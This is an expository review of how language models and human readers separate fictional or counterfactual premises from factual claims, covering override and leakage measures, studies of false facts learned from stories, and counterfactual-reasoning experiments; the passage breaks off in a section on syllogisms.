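# Whether language models keep fictional and counterfactual premises apart from factual claims

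## What keeping a premise inside its frame requires

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. People use these models to look up facts, but also to reason from premises that aren't factual, such as the plot of a novel, a thought experiment in ethics, or how a war would have gone if one battle had ended differently. Often both happen in the same conversation, so the model has to treat a false statement as true, reason from it correctly, and return to fact when the user wants it to.

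Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, built an experiment around questions such as "If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" The expected answer is Italy. If the user then asks, "Where is Paris?", the answer is France. A model can go wrong by ignoring the premise and answering France to the first question, or by carrying the premise over and answering Italy to the second.

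A premise is a statement that someone treats as true for some purpose, whether or not it is. In the question "If Paris were in Italy, which country would the Eiffel Tower be in?", the premise is that Paris is in Italy. The frame is the story, supposition or role within which the premise holds. Here the frame is a single "if" sentence, but in a long role-play it can last for hours. An exit signal is wording that shows the frame has ended and the user wants factual answers, such as "in reality" or "leaving the story aside". Override is answering a question inside the frame from world knowledge instead of the premise, such as saying that the tower is in France. Leakage is answering a question outside the frame as if the premise were true, such as stating as fact that Paris is in Italy.

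If a user has supposed that Paris is in Italy, "Where is Paris?" is a slightly poor test of leakage on its own. Most readers would take the plain present tense as a return to fact, but the user might still be asking within the supposition, so a model that answers "Italy" might only have misjudged which was meant. Asking "Back in the real world, where is Paris?" removes that ambiguity.

### Two places an answer can come from

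A model's stored knowledge is what it learned in training and holds in its weights, the many numbers that determine its predictions. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how developers train a model by giving it the opening of a passage, letting it predict what comes next, and adjusting the weights slightly to make the real continuation more probable. After enough passages about France, the weights connect Paris with France.

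The other source is the prompt, which is the text the model reads when it answers, including earlier turns of the conversation. Reading a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so a premise introduced there is gone once the conversation ends, unless the product saves it and includes it in a later prompt.

Finetuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of texts, does change the weights. A developer who finetunes a model on a thousand invented news reports about Paris being transferred to Italy acts directly on its stored knowledge. An exit signal is then less likely to work, because the fact it should bring back may have changed too.

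The Eiffel Tower question needs both sources at once. Yamin and colleagues split the job into "contextual override", which means suppressing the stored fact that Paris is in France, and "selective retrieval", which means still fetching the stored fact that the tower is in Paris. (Their contextual override is the desired behaviour. It is the reverse of override in the sense defined above, where stored knowledge beats the premise.)

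When a prompt conflicts with what a model learned in training, neither reliably determines the answer. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, points to studies in which models often ignore the prompt. But instructions can strongly affect which one a model follows. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, showed five models a one-sentence document containing a false answer, followed by a question. Told to use only the document, all five gave the false answer essentially every time. Told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 still gave it in 6% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 8%, while DeepSeek V3 gave it in 71%.

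One model can also rely on a passage when told to use its own knowledge, and on its own knowledge when told to use the passage. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told GPT-5.2 to answer from its own knowledge but still gave it a passage. Accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with the model's stored answer and 33.7% when it plausibly contradicted that answer. When the model was told to rely on the passage alone, its accuracy was about 31 points lower on passages that implausibly contradicted its stored knowledge than on those that agreed with it. The much better figure for GPT-5.5 probably comes from an easier test as well as a newer model, since Jeripity Venkata used a single bare sentence and warned the models that it might contain errors.

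### Four kinds of test question

A tester learns little by asking only about the Eiffel Tower. The tester needs to ask four kinds of question, and the Paris case provides all four.

| Kind of question | Paris example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| The premise itself | If Paris were in Italy, which country would Paris be in? | Italy |
| A consequence | If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand? | Italy |
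| A fact the premise leaves alone | If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Brandenburg Gate stand? | Germany |
| A fact asked after the frame ends | Back in the real world, which country is Paris in? | France |

The question about the premise itself is easy, since the answer is in the prompt, but it tests whether the model has adopted the premise at all. If the model answers "France" even here, it has not, and a wrong answer about the tower gives no further evidence about its reasoning.

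Working out the consequences of a premise requires combining it with stored knowledge. Children do something similar in pretend play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011) describes an experiment by Alan Leslie in which children at a pretend tea party watched an adult tip over one of several empty cups. Within the game, they treated the tipped cup as empty and the others as full, though nobody had told them what tipping does to imaginary tea. The entry calls applying real-world inferences to the pretence "mirroring". It calls keeping the effects of the pretence inside it "quarantining" (children don't expect the table to be wet), and it calls leakage of those effects "contagion".

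The tipped cup is empty both in the game and in fact, so a question about it cannot distinguish a child who is playing from one who is just looking. A question about an upright cup can, because that cup is empty in fact but not in the game. Likewise, a test for override or leakage must use questions whose answers differ between the frame and the world.

Questions about facts the premise doesn't change show whether a model applies the premise too broadly. Yamin and colleagues, for example, move New York to Canada in the premise and then ask what country the Eiffel Tower is in. The answer is still France, and a model that says "Canada" has only repeated the last country mentioned. Because this mistake happens inside the frame and the right answer comes from stored knowledge, it is neither override nor leakage.

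Friend argues in *The Real Foundation of Fictional Worlds* that readers could not follow even simple stories unless real-world facts held inside them. On her account, everything that is really true is also true in the story unless the work excludes it, so Candide has blood in his veins although Voltaire never mentions it. A post on Oxford University Press's blog argues instead that most real-world facts are irrelevant to a given fiction and are not part of it. The dispute matters less for testing than it seems, because Friend's claim is about what a reader would have to accept if the question came up, and a test question raises it.

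The harder problem is choosing which background facts to keep. The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out in 1947 that supposing something means keeping some facts and giving up others, and that it is hard to say which without circular reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) illustrates this with a pair of sentences from W. V. Quine: if Caesar had been in charge during the Korean War, he would have used the atom bomb; if Caesar had been in charge, he would have used catapults. Either can sound right, depending on whether the conversation is about his brutality or his weapons.

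The Paris examples have the same problem. Lyon may not be a safe choice of unaffected fact, because it lies between Paris and the Italian border, and an Italy big enough to include Paris might well include Lyon. Yamin and colleagues give "If Paris was in Spain, what language would be spoken in Paris?" as an example of a premise that plainly bears on the query, but a city can change countries and keep its language. The Eiffel Tower question depends on holding the tower fixed in Paris, yet one could argue that the French put it up for an exhibition in their own capital and would have built it wherever that capital was. The method is still usable, but testers should check the answer key on people first and drop the items on which those people disagree.

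### Override rate and leakage

Two numbers summarise a model's behaviour on these questions. The override rate is the share of inside questions that the model answers from the real world. Only questions whose answer the premise changes belong in the count, so the Brandenburg Gate stays out of it. Leakage is a difference between two rates:

leakage = (rate of premise-consistent answers after the exit signal) − (rate of premise-consistent answers with no premise given)

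Suppose two models each get 200 inside questions, 200 questions after an exit signal, and the same 200 questions in fresh conversations with no premise.

| Invented example | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Inside questions answered from the real world | 30 of 200 | 30 of 200 |
| Override rate | 15% | 15% |
| Premise-consistent answers after exit | 24 of 200 (12%) | 16 of 200 (8%) |
| Premise-consistent answers with no premise | 20 of 200 (10%) | 2 of 200 (1%) |
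| Leakage | 2 points | 7 points |

Model A gives most of its wrong answers whether or not anyone has mentioned the premise. This happens whenever a premise matches a common mistake. For example, a weak model that has just read "suppose Sydney were the capital of Australia" may name Sydney as the capital, but it might have done so anyway. Model B usually answers correctly without the premise and gets some answers wrong because of it. Without the last set of conversations, Model A would look worse than Model B. Leakage can also be negative, if mentioning the premise makes a model less likely to answer wrongly.

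Real data show the same pattern. Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, tested five models from 2022 or earlier, all long superseded. They measured how often each model gave "cabbages" a higher probability than "fish" as the ending of a sentence about cats in three settings: after "If cats were vegetarians", after that premise followed by "In reality", and with no premise. On their larger set of items, GPT-3 favored the counterfactual ending in 71.3%, 28.0% and 14.7% of cases respectively, which gives an override rate of 28.7% and leakage of 13.3 points.

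For RoBERTa, a smaller model, the three figures were 61.4%, 57.3% and 47.2%. Its rate after "In reality" was twice GPT-3's, and yet its leakage was lower, at 10.1 points, because it chose cabbages nearly half the time with no premise at all. BERT had the lowest leakage of these three, 4.2 points, and an override rate of 65.8%. It had hardly responded to the premise in the first place, and a model that never takes a premise up has nothing to leak. So the two measures need reporting together. (The control was also not quite exact, since the no-premise sentence lacked the words "In reality" and kept the "would". A stricter control repeats the exit question word for word.)

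RoBERTa's 47.2% suggests another precaution, which is to check that the model knows the relevant facts. A model that does not know what cats eat cannot answer from world knowledge, so its override rate means little. Sun and colleagues kept an item only if the model gave the same answer under several rephrasings and rejected the alternative. Tests without forced choices also need a separate category for answers that are neither factual nor consistent with the premise. In one of Jeripity Venkata's conditions, DeepSeek V3 gave such answers 25.5% of the time, and counting them all as override, or all as success, would have changed its score considerably.

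### What would count as representing a frame

Low scores on both measures are what a user wants. Whether they show that the model represents the frame is a further matter. Herrmann and Levinstein give a useful starting point in their account of how a model might represent truth: it would internally tag a sentence as true or false, and use the tag in working out what to write. For a frame the corresponding requirements are these:

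- The model marks the claim's status, so that "Paris is in Italy" as a supposition puts it in a different internal state from "Paris is in Italy" as a report.
- It uses that mark to govern inference on both sides of the boundary, drawing the consequences inside the frame and blocking them outside.
- It can drop the premise on request.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, makes the idea of a mark more exact, with four conditions that are together enough for an internal state R of a system to represent a feature z. R must carry information about z; the system must be able to exploit that information; exploiting it must enable robust behaviour to do with z, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in the circumstances; and R must play a causal part in producing that behaviour. Information here has its technical sense:

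I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z)

H(R) is the entropy of R, roughly how surprising its value is on average, and H(R | z) is how surprising it remains once z is known. Let z be whether a claim is supposed or asserted. If R has the same distribution in both cases, knowing z removes no surprise, so H(R) − H(R | z) is zero and R does not distinguish supposed claims from asserted ones. A difference above zero is necessary but not sufficient to show that R tracks the frame, because many internal states will correlate with the word "if".

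Yetman's contrast is with a system that works by memorisation and table look-up, and such a system could do well on the Paris example. Suppose a program answers with the last country named in the prompt until an exit signal appears, and afterwards answers from a list of facts. It puts Paris in Italy, the Eiffel Tower in Italy, and then Paris back in France, with an override rate of zero and no leakage. Yet nothing in it connects the tower with Paris. A question about the Brandenburg Gate would reveal this, because the program would put that in Italy too. The copying rule is plausible, since Yamin and colleagues saw small models learn it during finetuning.

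Li and colleagues suspected that the language models they tested might favour "cabbages" simply because "vegetarians" was nearby, without recognising that the premise was a supposition. Their "In reality" sentences tested for this, and GPT-2's preference for cabbages barely changed, from 53.7% to 51.9%. GPT-3's fell steeply on the larger set, but Li and colleagues did not conclude that it understood counterfactuals. They suggested that, with enough exposure, it might have learned how words like "if" and "because" strengthen or weaken the association between nearby words and later ones.

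More varied questions make shortcuts of this kind harder to sustain, because each new wording, subject and length of frame needs another rule. To exclude every shortcut, though, a tester has to look inside the model, either with a probe (a simple classifier that reads a property such as truth from the model's internal activity) or by altering a candidate mark directly. If the mark is real, switching it from "supposed" to "asserted" without changing the prompt should make the model answer "Italy" to the later question about Paris.

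## The human baseline: what readers carry from fiction into belief

Adults who know that a novel is fiction still come away from it believing some false things about the world. Psychologists have measured this since the early 1990s, usually by planting false statements in a story and later asking readers factual questions. Here the story is the frame, the planted statement is the premise, and a reader who repeats the statement on the factual test shows leakage. The amount of leakage in readers provides a baseline for comparison with language models.

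### Planting errors in stories

Much of this work uses one short story, "The Kidnapping", from an experiment that Gerrig and Prentice (1991) reported in *The Representation of Fictional Information*. In the plot, as described in Appel and Richter's *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (2007), a radical political group takes a student called Brad prisoner, but his parents and friends turn out to have staged the kidnapping. The characters also discuss real-world topics. Half of their claims about these topics are true and half are false, and one of the false ones is that most forms of mental illness are contagious. Readers then judged whether related statements were true in the real world, and they took longer when the story had contained the false version.

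Gerrig and Prentice distinguished general claims like these from details specific to the story's setting. Readers were more likely to use the general claims in their judgments about the real world.

A slower answer is only weak evidence of belief. In 1997 Prentice, Gerrig and Bailis asked readers how far they agreed with each claim, and found that the story had made them agree more with the false ones. The effect was smaller when the story was set at the readers' own university, perhaps because the familiar setting made them more critical. Wheeler, Green and Brock tried to reproduce both results in 1999. According to Appel and Richter, they reproduced only the first, because their readers moved towards the false claims wherever the story was set.

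Agreement ratings don't measure whether a reader would produce the false claim unprompted. Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, had people read short stories and, after a short delay, tested their general knowledge. One error planted in stories in this line of work is that Oslo is the capital of Finland. When asked for the capital of Finland, readers who have seen the error answer "Oslo" more often than readers who have not.

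*Story stimuli for instantiating true and false beliefs about the world* (Salovich, Imundo and Rapp, 2022) probably has the most convenient design for testing a model today. Salovich and colleagues wrote 39 everyday conversations of 125 to 150 words, each in two versions, one with a true claim and one with its false counterpart. Each participant read 26 conversations and then judged 39 statements as true or false. Thirteen of the statements covered topics from the conversations the participant had not read, which gives a control rate. The researchers presented the judgment task as a general-knowledge test and asked participants to answer from prior knowledge, which works as an exit signal from the fiction.

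| Participants | Errors with no story on the topic | Errors after a true claim | Errors after a false claim | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 people, matched to the US census | 34% | 29% | 50% | 16 points |
| 42 people recruited online | 29% | 23% | 38% | 9 points |
| 133 people recruited online, who also rated their confidence | 38% | 36% | 44% | 6 points |

Leakage here is the false-claim column minus the no-story column. Subtracting the true-claim column instead would give 21 points in the first row, but 5 of those points come from errors that the true stories prevented.

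The 50% in the first row is what people would score by guessing, but the stories didn't necessarily erase what they knew, because the set includes popular misconceptions. When Salovich and colleagues tested the statements without any stories, about nine in ten people knew that aerobic exercise strengthens the heart and lungs, but fewer than half knew that a penny dropped from the Empire State Building would do little harm. Even with the same stories, the effect ranged from 6 to 16 points, which is a good reason not to quote a single figure for how much people carry from fiction into belief.

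In the largest of the three groups, people were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. That gap narrowed after a false claim, but the change fell just short of statistical significance (p = .07). Salovich and colleagues had found the same pattern in an earlier experiment with "The Kidnapping".

### Errors that readers could have caught

Readers can pick up errors from fiction even when they already know the correct answer. In *Creating illusions of knowledge*, Fazio, Barber and colleagues (2013) asked people general-knowledge questions two weeks before giving them stories that contradicted well-known facts. One story, for example, credited Franklin with inventing the light bulb. On the final test, people repeated the stories' errors on questions they had earlier answered correctly, including questions they had answered with the highest level of confidence. The effect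 was as large for facts they had known as for facts they hadn't.

This is the human equivalent of checking what a model knows before testing it for override or leakage. The result is surprising, but the effect has a limit. Abendroth and Richter (2026) cite evidence in *More than true or false* that readers rely on false information when they find it plausible and much less when they don't. Franklin is a plausible inventor of the light bulb because people know him as an inventor and connect him with electricity. A story crediting Napoleon would presumably mislead fewer readers.

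Knowledge protects readers better against a story's errors if they have just seen it. In the experiments behind *Recent study, but not retrieval, of knowledge protects against learning errors*, some participants studied the questions with their correct answers a few minutes before reading the misleading stories, and others did so a week before. Recent study helped, but recalling the answers instead of reading them did not, which suggests that having the fact fresh in mind is not all that matters.

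### What happens over two weeks

Appel and Richter adapted "The Kidnapping" by setting it in Heidelberg and adding a love story. They gave it to 58 people, while another 23 read an unrelated story. Half of the 58 answered questions about their beliefs immediately, and the other half did so about two weeks later. On topics where their story had contained a false claim, the first group endorsed the truth 0.34 points less than the control readers did on a nine-point scale. The second group endorsed it 0.61 points less. Psychologists call a persuasive effect that grows with time an absolute sleeper effect.

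The persistence is clearer than the growth. Appel and Richter's statistical test compares false claims with true ones, and endorsement after true claims was also somewhat higher in the delayed group (0.15 points above the control readers, against 0.00). For the false claims alone the increase is 0.27 points. Each group's figure has a standard error of 0.13, so the standard error of the difference is about

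√(0.13² + 0.13²) ≈ 0.18

and the increase is about one and a half standard errors, short of the two that researchers usually ask for. With 29 people in each group, that isn't surprising. A tester can safely take from this that leakage from a story can last two weeks, and should be more careful about saying that it gets worse.

Appel and Richter also asked how certain people were of each answer. Just after reading, people who had read false claims were less certain than the control readers, but after two weeks the difference had nearly disappeared. Appel and Richter take this to mean that readers had absorbed the claims into their ordinary knowledge. That may be right, but the change in certainty over time was not statistically significant (p = .32).

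### Warnings, labels and debriefings

Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, tried to make readers more careful. According to OnFiction's *Research Bulletin* (2013), they started from the idea that readers need motivation to detect errors, the mental capacity to do so, or both. They first warned students about errors in the stories, but the warning did not reduce how much the students relied on them. Then they warned everyone and gave some people versions written at an American sixth-grade reading level (age 11 or 12). Simpler prose should have left more attention for spotting errors, but those readers did no better than readers of the harder versions. Making people actively monitor for errors as they read reduced their reliance on the stories' errors but did not eliminate it.

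Ecker and colleagues, in *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), studied information that people first believed and then learned was wrong. A warning that explained in detail how such information continues to affect people's reasoning reduced the effect more than a reminder that facts sometimes go unchecked.

The nearest human equivalent of an exit signal is a debriefing, in which experimenters tell participants afterwards what was false. In *Debriefing works*, Greene and Murphy (2023) showed readers of an Irish news site four true stories about COVID-19 and two invented ones, including one in which chilli peppers slowed the virus. They debriefed the readers in detail and followed up a week later, with a final sample of 1,547. Participants believed the invented stories less than before and had fewer false memories of the events. Greene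 and Murphy debriefed everyone to avoid leaving anyone misinformed during the pandemic, so ordinary forgetting may explain part of the decline. Participants also became less willing to believe invented stories they had never seen. Testers who use this design should therefore also measure belief in true stories, because an exit signal that made people or models doubt everything would look successful if the test contained only false stories.

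Calling a text fiction is a much milder intervention, and it may do very little. In *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact*, Hartung, Withers and colleagues (2017) ran an online experiment with 2,100 people, 1,742 of whom were in the final sample. Each person read one of four short stories, with an introduction calling it either fictional or based on true events. They found no evidence that the label affected how absorbed people were, how much they liked the story or how well they remembered its events. Earlier experiments had found differences, but they told readers that a text came from a newspaper or from a novel. That changes the style people expect and their purpose in reading, as well as whether they think the text is true.

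Hartung and colleagues didn't test whether readers came to believe anything false. Green and Brock, psychologists at Ohio State University, had studied beliefs directly in 2000. According to *The Problem of Evidence (2)*, a University of Cambridge blog post, one of their experiments compared fact with fiction and found that the story changed beliefs equally in both cases.

### Four explanations

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert proposed that people cannot understand a statement without at first accepting it. In his account, rejecting it is a second step that takes effort, and a reader caught up in a plot may never take it. If so, leakage should fall when the text is easier to read or when readers enjoy thinking hard. But leakage did not fall with Marsh and Fazio's simpler stories, and in Appel and Richter's study, the participants who most enjoyed effortful thinking were no less affected by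 the false claims. The success of active monitoring fits Gilbert's account, but it also fits any account in which readers usually fail to spot the error.

Abendroth and Richter hold that readers check what they read against their knowledge and beliefs all the time, without trying to. One sign of this is that people who only have to judge some unrelated feature of a statement, such as the spelling of its last word, are slower to say "yes" when the statement is false. In their own experiments with claims about disputed scientific topics, the slowdown appeared for false claims that went against the reader's beliefs. For false claims that agreed with those beliefs, responses were about as fast as for true ones. If that is how the check works, it mostly catches claims that strike the reader as implausible, and a plausible error gets through whether or not understanding begins with acceptance.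 (These were single statements, though, and a story may dull the check further.)

Another explanation is that readers remember the claim but forget where they got it. This predicts little leakage at first and more later. It is well supported that readers forget the source. Appel and Richter cite Marsh, Meade and Roediger's finding that soon after reading, people can usually say that a fact came from the story, but are worse at this a week later. Forgetting the source can't be the whole explanation, though, because people repeat story errors within minutes. Appel and Richter suggest testing the explanation directly by reminding people of the story when asking the questions. If forgetting the source causes the sleeper effect, the reminder should remove it.

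Most people know that unicorns are imaginary without remembering where they first learned of them. Gander, Szita and colleagues therefore argue in *Memory of Fictional Information* (2023) that remembering sources is only one way people keep fact and fiction apart. People can also reason from the content of a memory, and a memory may be linked directly to the concept of fiction. The counterpart of such a link in a language model would be an internal marker that a claim is only a supposition.

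Green and Brock emphasise absorption, which psychologists call transportation. A reader who is lost in a story judges events by the standards of the story's world and has little attention left for doubting them. This account predicts strong and lasting effects that don't depend on how much a person likes to analyse things. Appel and Richter's results are consistent with it, although they did not measure their readers' mental processes. But leakage also occurs when there is hardly anything to be absorbed in, as Salovich and colleagues found with 150 words of conversation between neighbours. Absorption might even reduce leakage. Fazio, Dolan and Marsh point out in *Learning misinformation from fictional sources* that following a plot encourages readers to connect events, which makes them less likely to remember a stray fact that a character mentions.

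Potts and colleagues considered the possibility that readers store what they learn from a story separately from their other knowledge. The experiments rule out the strict version, which predicts that nothing from a story affects readers' beliefs about the real world, but a weaker version is still possible. In their second experiment, Gerrig and Prentice found that information from fiction keeps some signs of being stored separately, and they concluded that readers form a "hybrid" of separate and integrated storage. That would explain why general claims carry over into belief more easily than details of a story's setting, and why readers of *Harry Potter* do not end up thinking that there is a school for wizards.

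Most of these findings can be explained if readers check claims for plausibility and keep fiction only partly separate from their other beliefs. This account has more difficulty with Fazio and colleagues' readers, whose confident knowledge should have made the false claims seem implausible. Probably a fact has to come to mind during reading before a reader can notice a conflict with it, and people do not recall everything they know about light bulbs each time a character mentions one. Recently studying the answers would then help by making them come to mind more easily, but this does not explain why recalling them did not help.

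### Errors in the other direction

Readers also have mild trouble with override. *Expecting the unexpected*, a paper on how world knowledge and context interact during reading, describes an eye-tracking experiment by Warren and colleagues in which people read about Harry Potter using a microwave either to heat some tough bread or to "teach" it. At first their eyes stayed longer on the impossible version, but measures of later processing showed no difference. Readers initially relied on world knowledge and then accepted the story, even though nothing in the *Harry Potter* books suggests that bread can learn. Other experiments have produced different results, and reading times don't give an override rate, because nobody asked these readers a question they could get wrong. People more often resist the terms of moral dilemmas outright.

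Research reviewed by Strouse, Nyhout and Ganea (2018) in *The Role of Book Features in Young Children's Transfer of Information* suggests that young children are more prone to dismiss a story's facts as fiction than to believe its fantasy. They give the example of a picture book about cavies, a kind of South American animal, that talk and wear clothes. The child has to work out that cavies are real but don't talk. Children aged 4 to 8, for instance, are more likely to say that something improbable is impossible than to accept something impossible. A child who judges a book this way will reject some of the facts it was meant to teach.

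Talking animals and fantastical settings seem to interfere most with what children learn from a book when the lesson concerns biology or how to solve a problem. They interfere less with lessons in physics, possibly because children more readily accept departures from reality in physics. Each of these comparisons rests on only one to three studies, so the pattern could easily change.

Strouse and colleagues also distinguish learning, which is being able to repeat what the book said, from transfer, which is applying it to a new case. A child might remember that the green frog in the book hid on a leaf but not realize that a brown lizard could hide on a rock. The same distinction is useful in testing for leakage. Someone who answers "Oslo" to the question about Finland's capital may only have picked up a word, whereas someone who goes on to say that Finland's parliament meets in Oslo has inferred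 something new from the error.

### Making a fair comparison with a model

Comparing a model with people fairly requires giving them equally plausible false statements. If the model reads that Paris is in Italy and the people read that Oslo is the capital of Finland, the model has the easier task. Giving both the same items solves only part of the problem, because models know more. Salovich and colleagues' participants were wrong about roughly a third of the statements even without a story to mislead them. Their leakage therefore mixes learning something false about an unfamiliar topic with giving up something they knew, and only the second is possible for a model that knows nearly all the answers. Fazio and colleagues' pre-test deals with this if the tester compares people and models only on items that each of them got right beforehand. New stories in the same format would also be safer,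 since a current model may well have seen the published ones in training.

Delay is harder to match, because the readers in these experiments answered from memory, after minutes or weeks. A model answering later in the same conversation still has the whole story in its prompt, which is more like a reader who can look back at the book. That should make it easier to see where a claim came from, but it also keeps the false claim in view. A tester can't learn from Salovich and colleagues' figures or Appel and Richter's how people would do under those conditions.

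The model and the people should also get the same warning, such as "the following story contains false statements", at the same point. If the model is told to mark each error while reading, the people should do the same, because in Marsh and Fazio's experiments that task helped when a warning had not. After the story, "answer from your general knowledge" is a weaker signal that the fiction has ended than a list of what was false.

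Not all leakage from fiction into belief is a mistake, since fiction contains many true facts and people are right to learn from it. Marsh, Butler and Umanath (2012), in *Using Fictional Sources in the Classroom*, note that teachers commonly use fiction to teach and that it can help students learn. In the experiments in *Using Popular Films to Enhance Classroom Learning*, students remembered correct information from a text better a week later if they had also watched a film clip that agreed with it.

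Suppose that a novelist is nine times as likely to include an incidental claim about the world if it is true as if it is false. (The number is invented.) By Bayes' rule, a reader should then multiply the odds that the claim is true by nine:

odds after reading = 9 × odds before reading

A reader who had no idea either way, with odds of 1:1, should now be 90% sure of the claim. This reader can repeat a false claim without having reasoned badly, because readers had no way of knowing that the experimenters had made half of the claims in "The Kidnapping" false, which made the story worthless as evidence. A reader who is 99.9% sure that the Pacific is the largest ocean should still answer the Pacific after a story says it is the Atlantic, because the odds on the Atlantic rise only from 1:999 to 9:999, which is still under 1%. Reasonable learning can therefore justify much of what Salovich and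 colleagues measured, but very little of what Fazio and colleagues found among their most confident readers.

The same rule sets a stricter standard for explicit suppositions. A user who writes "suppose Paris were in Italy" has given no evidence about where Paris is, so the odds should not change, and any leakage is an error. Human scores on stories are therefore a fair baseline for a model that has read a story, but probably too lenient for one asked to suppose something.

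## Testing whether a model reasons from a premise it knows to be false

To answer the Eiffel Tower question, a model has to set aside one stored fact about Paris while still using another. If it disregarded everything it knew about Paris, it could not connect the tower to the city, and could only guess or repeat a word from the question.

### Four kinds of premise

Yamin and colleagues first tested this on commercial models. Each prompt told the model to assume that one event causes another, then asked a yes/no question about cause and effect. The premise could reinforce what the model had learned in training, add to it, contradict it or be irrelevant to the question.

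| Premise | Example | Question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforces | Excessive rain causes flooding | Does excessive rain cause infrastructure damage? | 90% to 100% for every model |
| Adds | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables | Does excessive rain improve Timmy's health? | 60% to 75%; about 90% after finetuning |
| Contradicts | Excessive rain causes deserts to expand | Does excessive rain promote cactus growth? | Near 50%; slightly better after finetuning |
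| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks | Does excessive rain lead to flooding? | High for every model; nearly perfect for GPT-5 |

The models were GPT-4o (2024), with and without an instruction to think step by step; a copy of GPT-4o finetuned on 160 worked examples; and GPT-5 (2025) in its reasoning mode. Neither step-by-step thinking nor GPT-5's reasoning mode helped much when the premise contradicted what the model knew. Yamin and colleagues regard added information as a milder form of contradiction, since a model probably expects that rain doesn't make children eat vegetables.

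Guessing would give a score near 50%, but so could other behaviour. If the premise reverses the right answer to every question, a model that always answers from stored knowledge scores zero. A score of 50% then means the model follows the premise about half the time, and Yamin and colleagues do describe answers that switched between the stored fact and the supplied one. But if the premise changes only half of the answers, a model whose stored knowledge always overrides the premise also scores 50%. The override rate separates these cases because it counts only questions whose answer the premise changes.

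### A model trained on invented facts

Developers of commercial models usually add a stage of training that rewards factual answers, and Yamin and colleagues suspected that this makes it harder for a model to accept a false premise. To remove that influence, they trained small transformers (the type of network behind most current language models) from scratch on an artificial graph of facts. Each fact links two invented entities, much as "is in the city of" links the Eiffel Tower to Paris and "is in the country of" links Paris to France. Before introducing any false premise, the researchers trained the models on all the individual facts and some of the two-step combinations, which chain two facts, until the models could work out combinations that were not in the training data.

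They then finetuned it on two-step questions with a premise. The premise changed the first step (or "hop") in a third of the questions, changed the second in another third, and was irrelevant in the rest. Here are everyday equivalents, with the answers that two simple strategies would give.

| Question | Ignoring the premise | Copying the premise | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop: if Paris were in Spain, which language would its people speak? | French | Spain | Spanish |
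| Second hop: if Paris were in Italy, which country would the Eiffel Tower be in? | France | Italy | Italy |
| Irrelevant: if New York were in Canada, which country would the Eiffel Tower be in? | France | Canada | France |

The model soon learned to copy the entity named in the premise, which always gives the right answer on second-hop questions. It never did well on questions with irrelevant premises, although a third of its finetuning examples had them. It could combine a premise with stored facts, but it had not learned to tell when the premise was relevant.

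Questions with irrelevant premises need only stored facts, and the model had known those facts before finetuning. Yamin and colleagues conclude that finetuning had degraded its stored knowledge. To check whether any change of task would do the same, they finetuned the original model to write out the steps of ordinary factual questions, and it reached 100%. That makes a general loss from finetuning unlikely. But the first finetuned model may not have lost the facts, because a model that copies "Canada" may still have the tower's location in its weights and not use it. Asking that first model for the same facts with no premise in the prompt would settle this.

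In another experiment, the researchers mixed counterfactual examples into the original training. Accuracy then approached 100% even on the worst-performing of the three kinds of question, and it rose faster when a special symbol marked the counterfactual examples. So a small transformer can learn to use a premise selectively. The difficulty seems to be teaching it this after the original training, from a narrow set of examples.

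### How a test can miss blind copying

Yamin and colleagues call ignoring the premise "context-ignoring" and following it blindly "context-overfitting". The commercial models mostly ignored the premise, doing badly on contradictions and well on irrelevant premises. The small transformers followed it blindly. Finetuning improved GPT-4o's accuracy with irrelevant premises but reduced that of Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller open model.

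A test with only relevant premises can miss blind following, because a model that copies the premise scores 100% on 100 second-hop questions. First-hop questions catch the crudest copying, since "Spain" is not a language, but a multiple-choice version offering French and Spanish would not catch a model that picks whatever goes best with "Spain". Suppose a tester replaces 50 of the 100 second-hop questions with irrelevant-premise ones. A model that always copies the premise and a model that always ignores it both score 50% overall. Scoring the two types of question separately distinguishes the models, because the copier scores 100% on the second-hop questions and 0% on the irrelevant-premise ones, while the other model scores the reverse.

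*What If the TV Was Off?* (2023), a test for models that answer questions about pictures, has this gap. Its designers required every supposition to change the answer, to check that the model had understood it. This is a sensible guard against override, but it left no questions on which the right response is to disregard the supposition. It also produced questions such as "Would the ground be wet if it was raining?", which a model can answer without looking at the picture.

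Tests with irrelevant premises need their own control, because a model can answer wrongly without following the premise. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put unrelated sentences before simple prompts such as "The capital of Germany is" and measured the score that a model gives the right next word. Adding "Computers are useful" lowered the score for "Berlin" by 1.1, and a longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3. The false statement that the capital is Munich lowered it only slightly more, by 2.6. If the scores of all other words stayed the same, a fall of 2.3 would cut the odds of "Berlin" to a tenth. The study used five open models without conversational training, the largest with about 8 billion weights, and bigger models may be less affected. Still, a tester who finds errors after "If New York were in Canada" should also try an unrelated sentence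 before concluding that the supposition caused them.

### Believable conclusions

Logic problems are a cleaner test because rules determine what follows from the premises. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, so judging validity means supposing the premises and setting aside what one knows about the conclusion. People often accept invalid arguments when the conclusion is believable and reject valid ones when it is not, a tendency psychologists call belief bias.

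Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, use this example of a syllogism, an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

> All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers.

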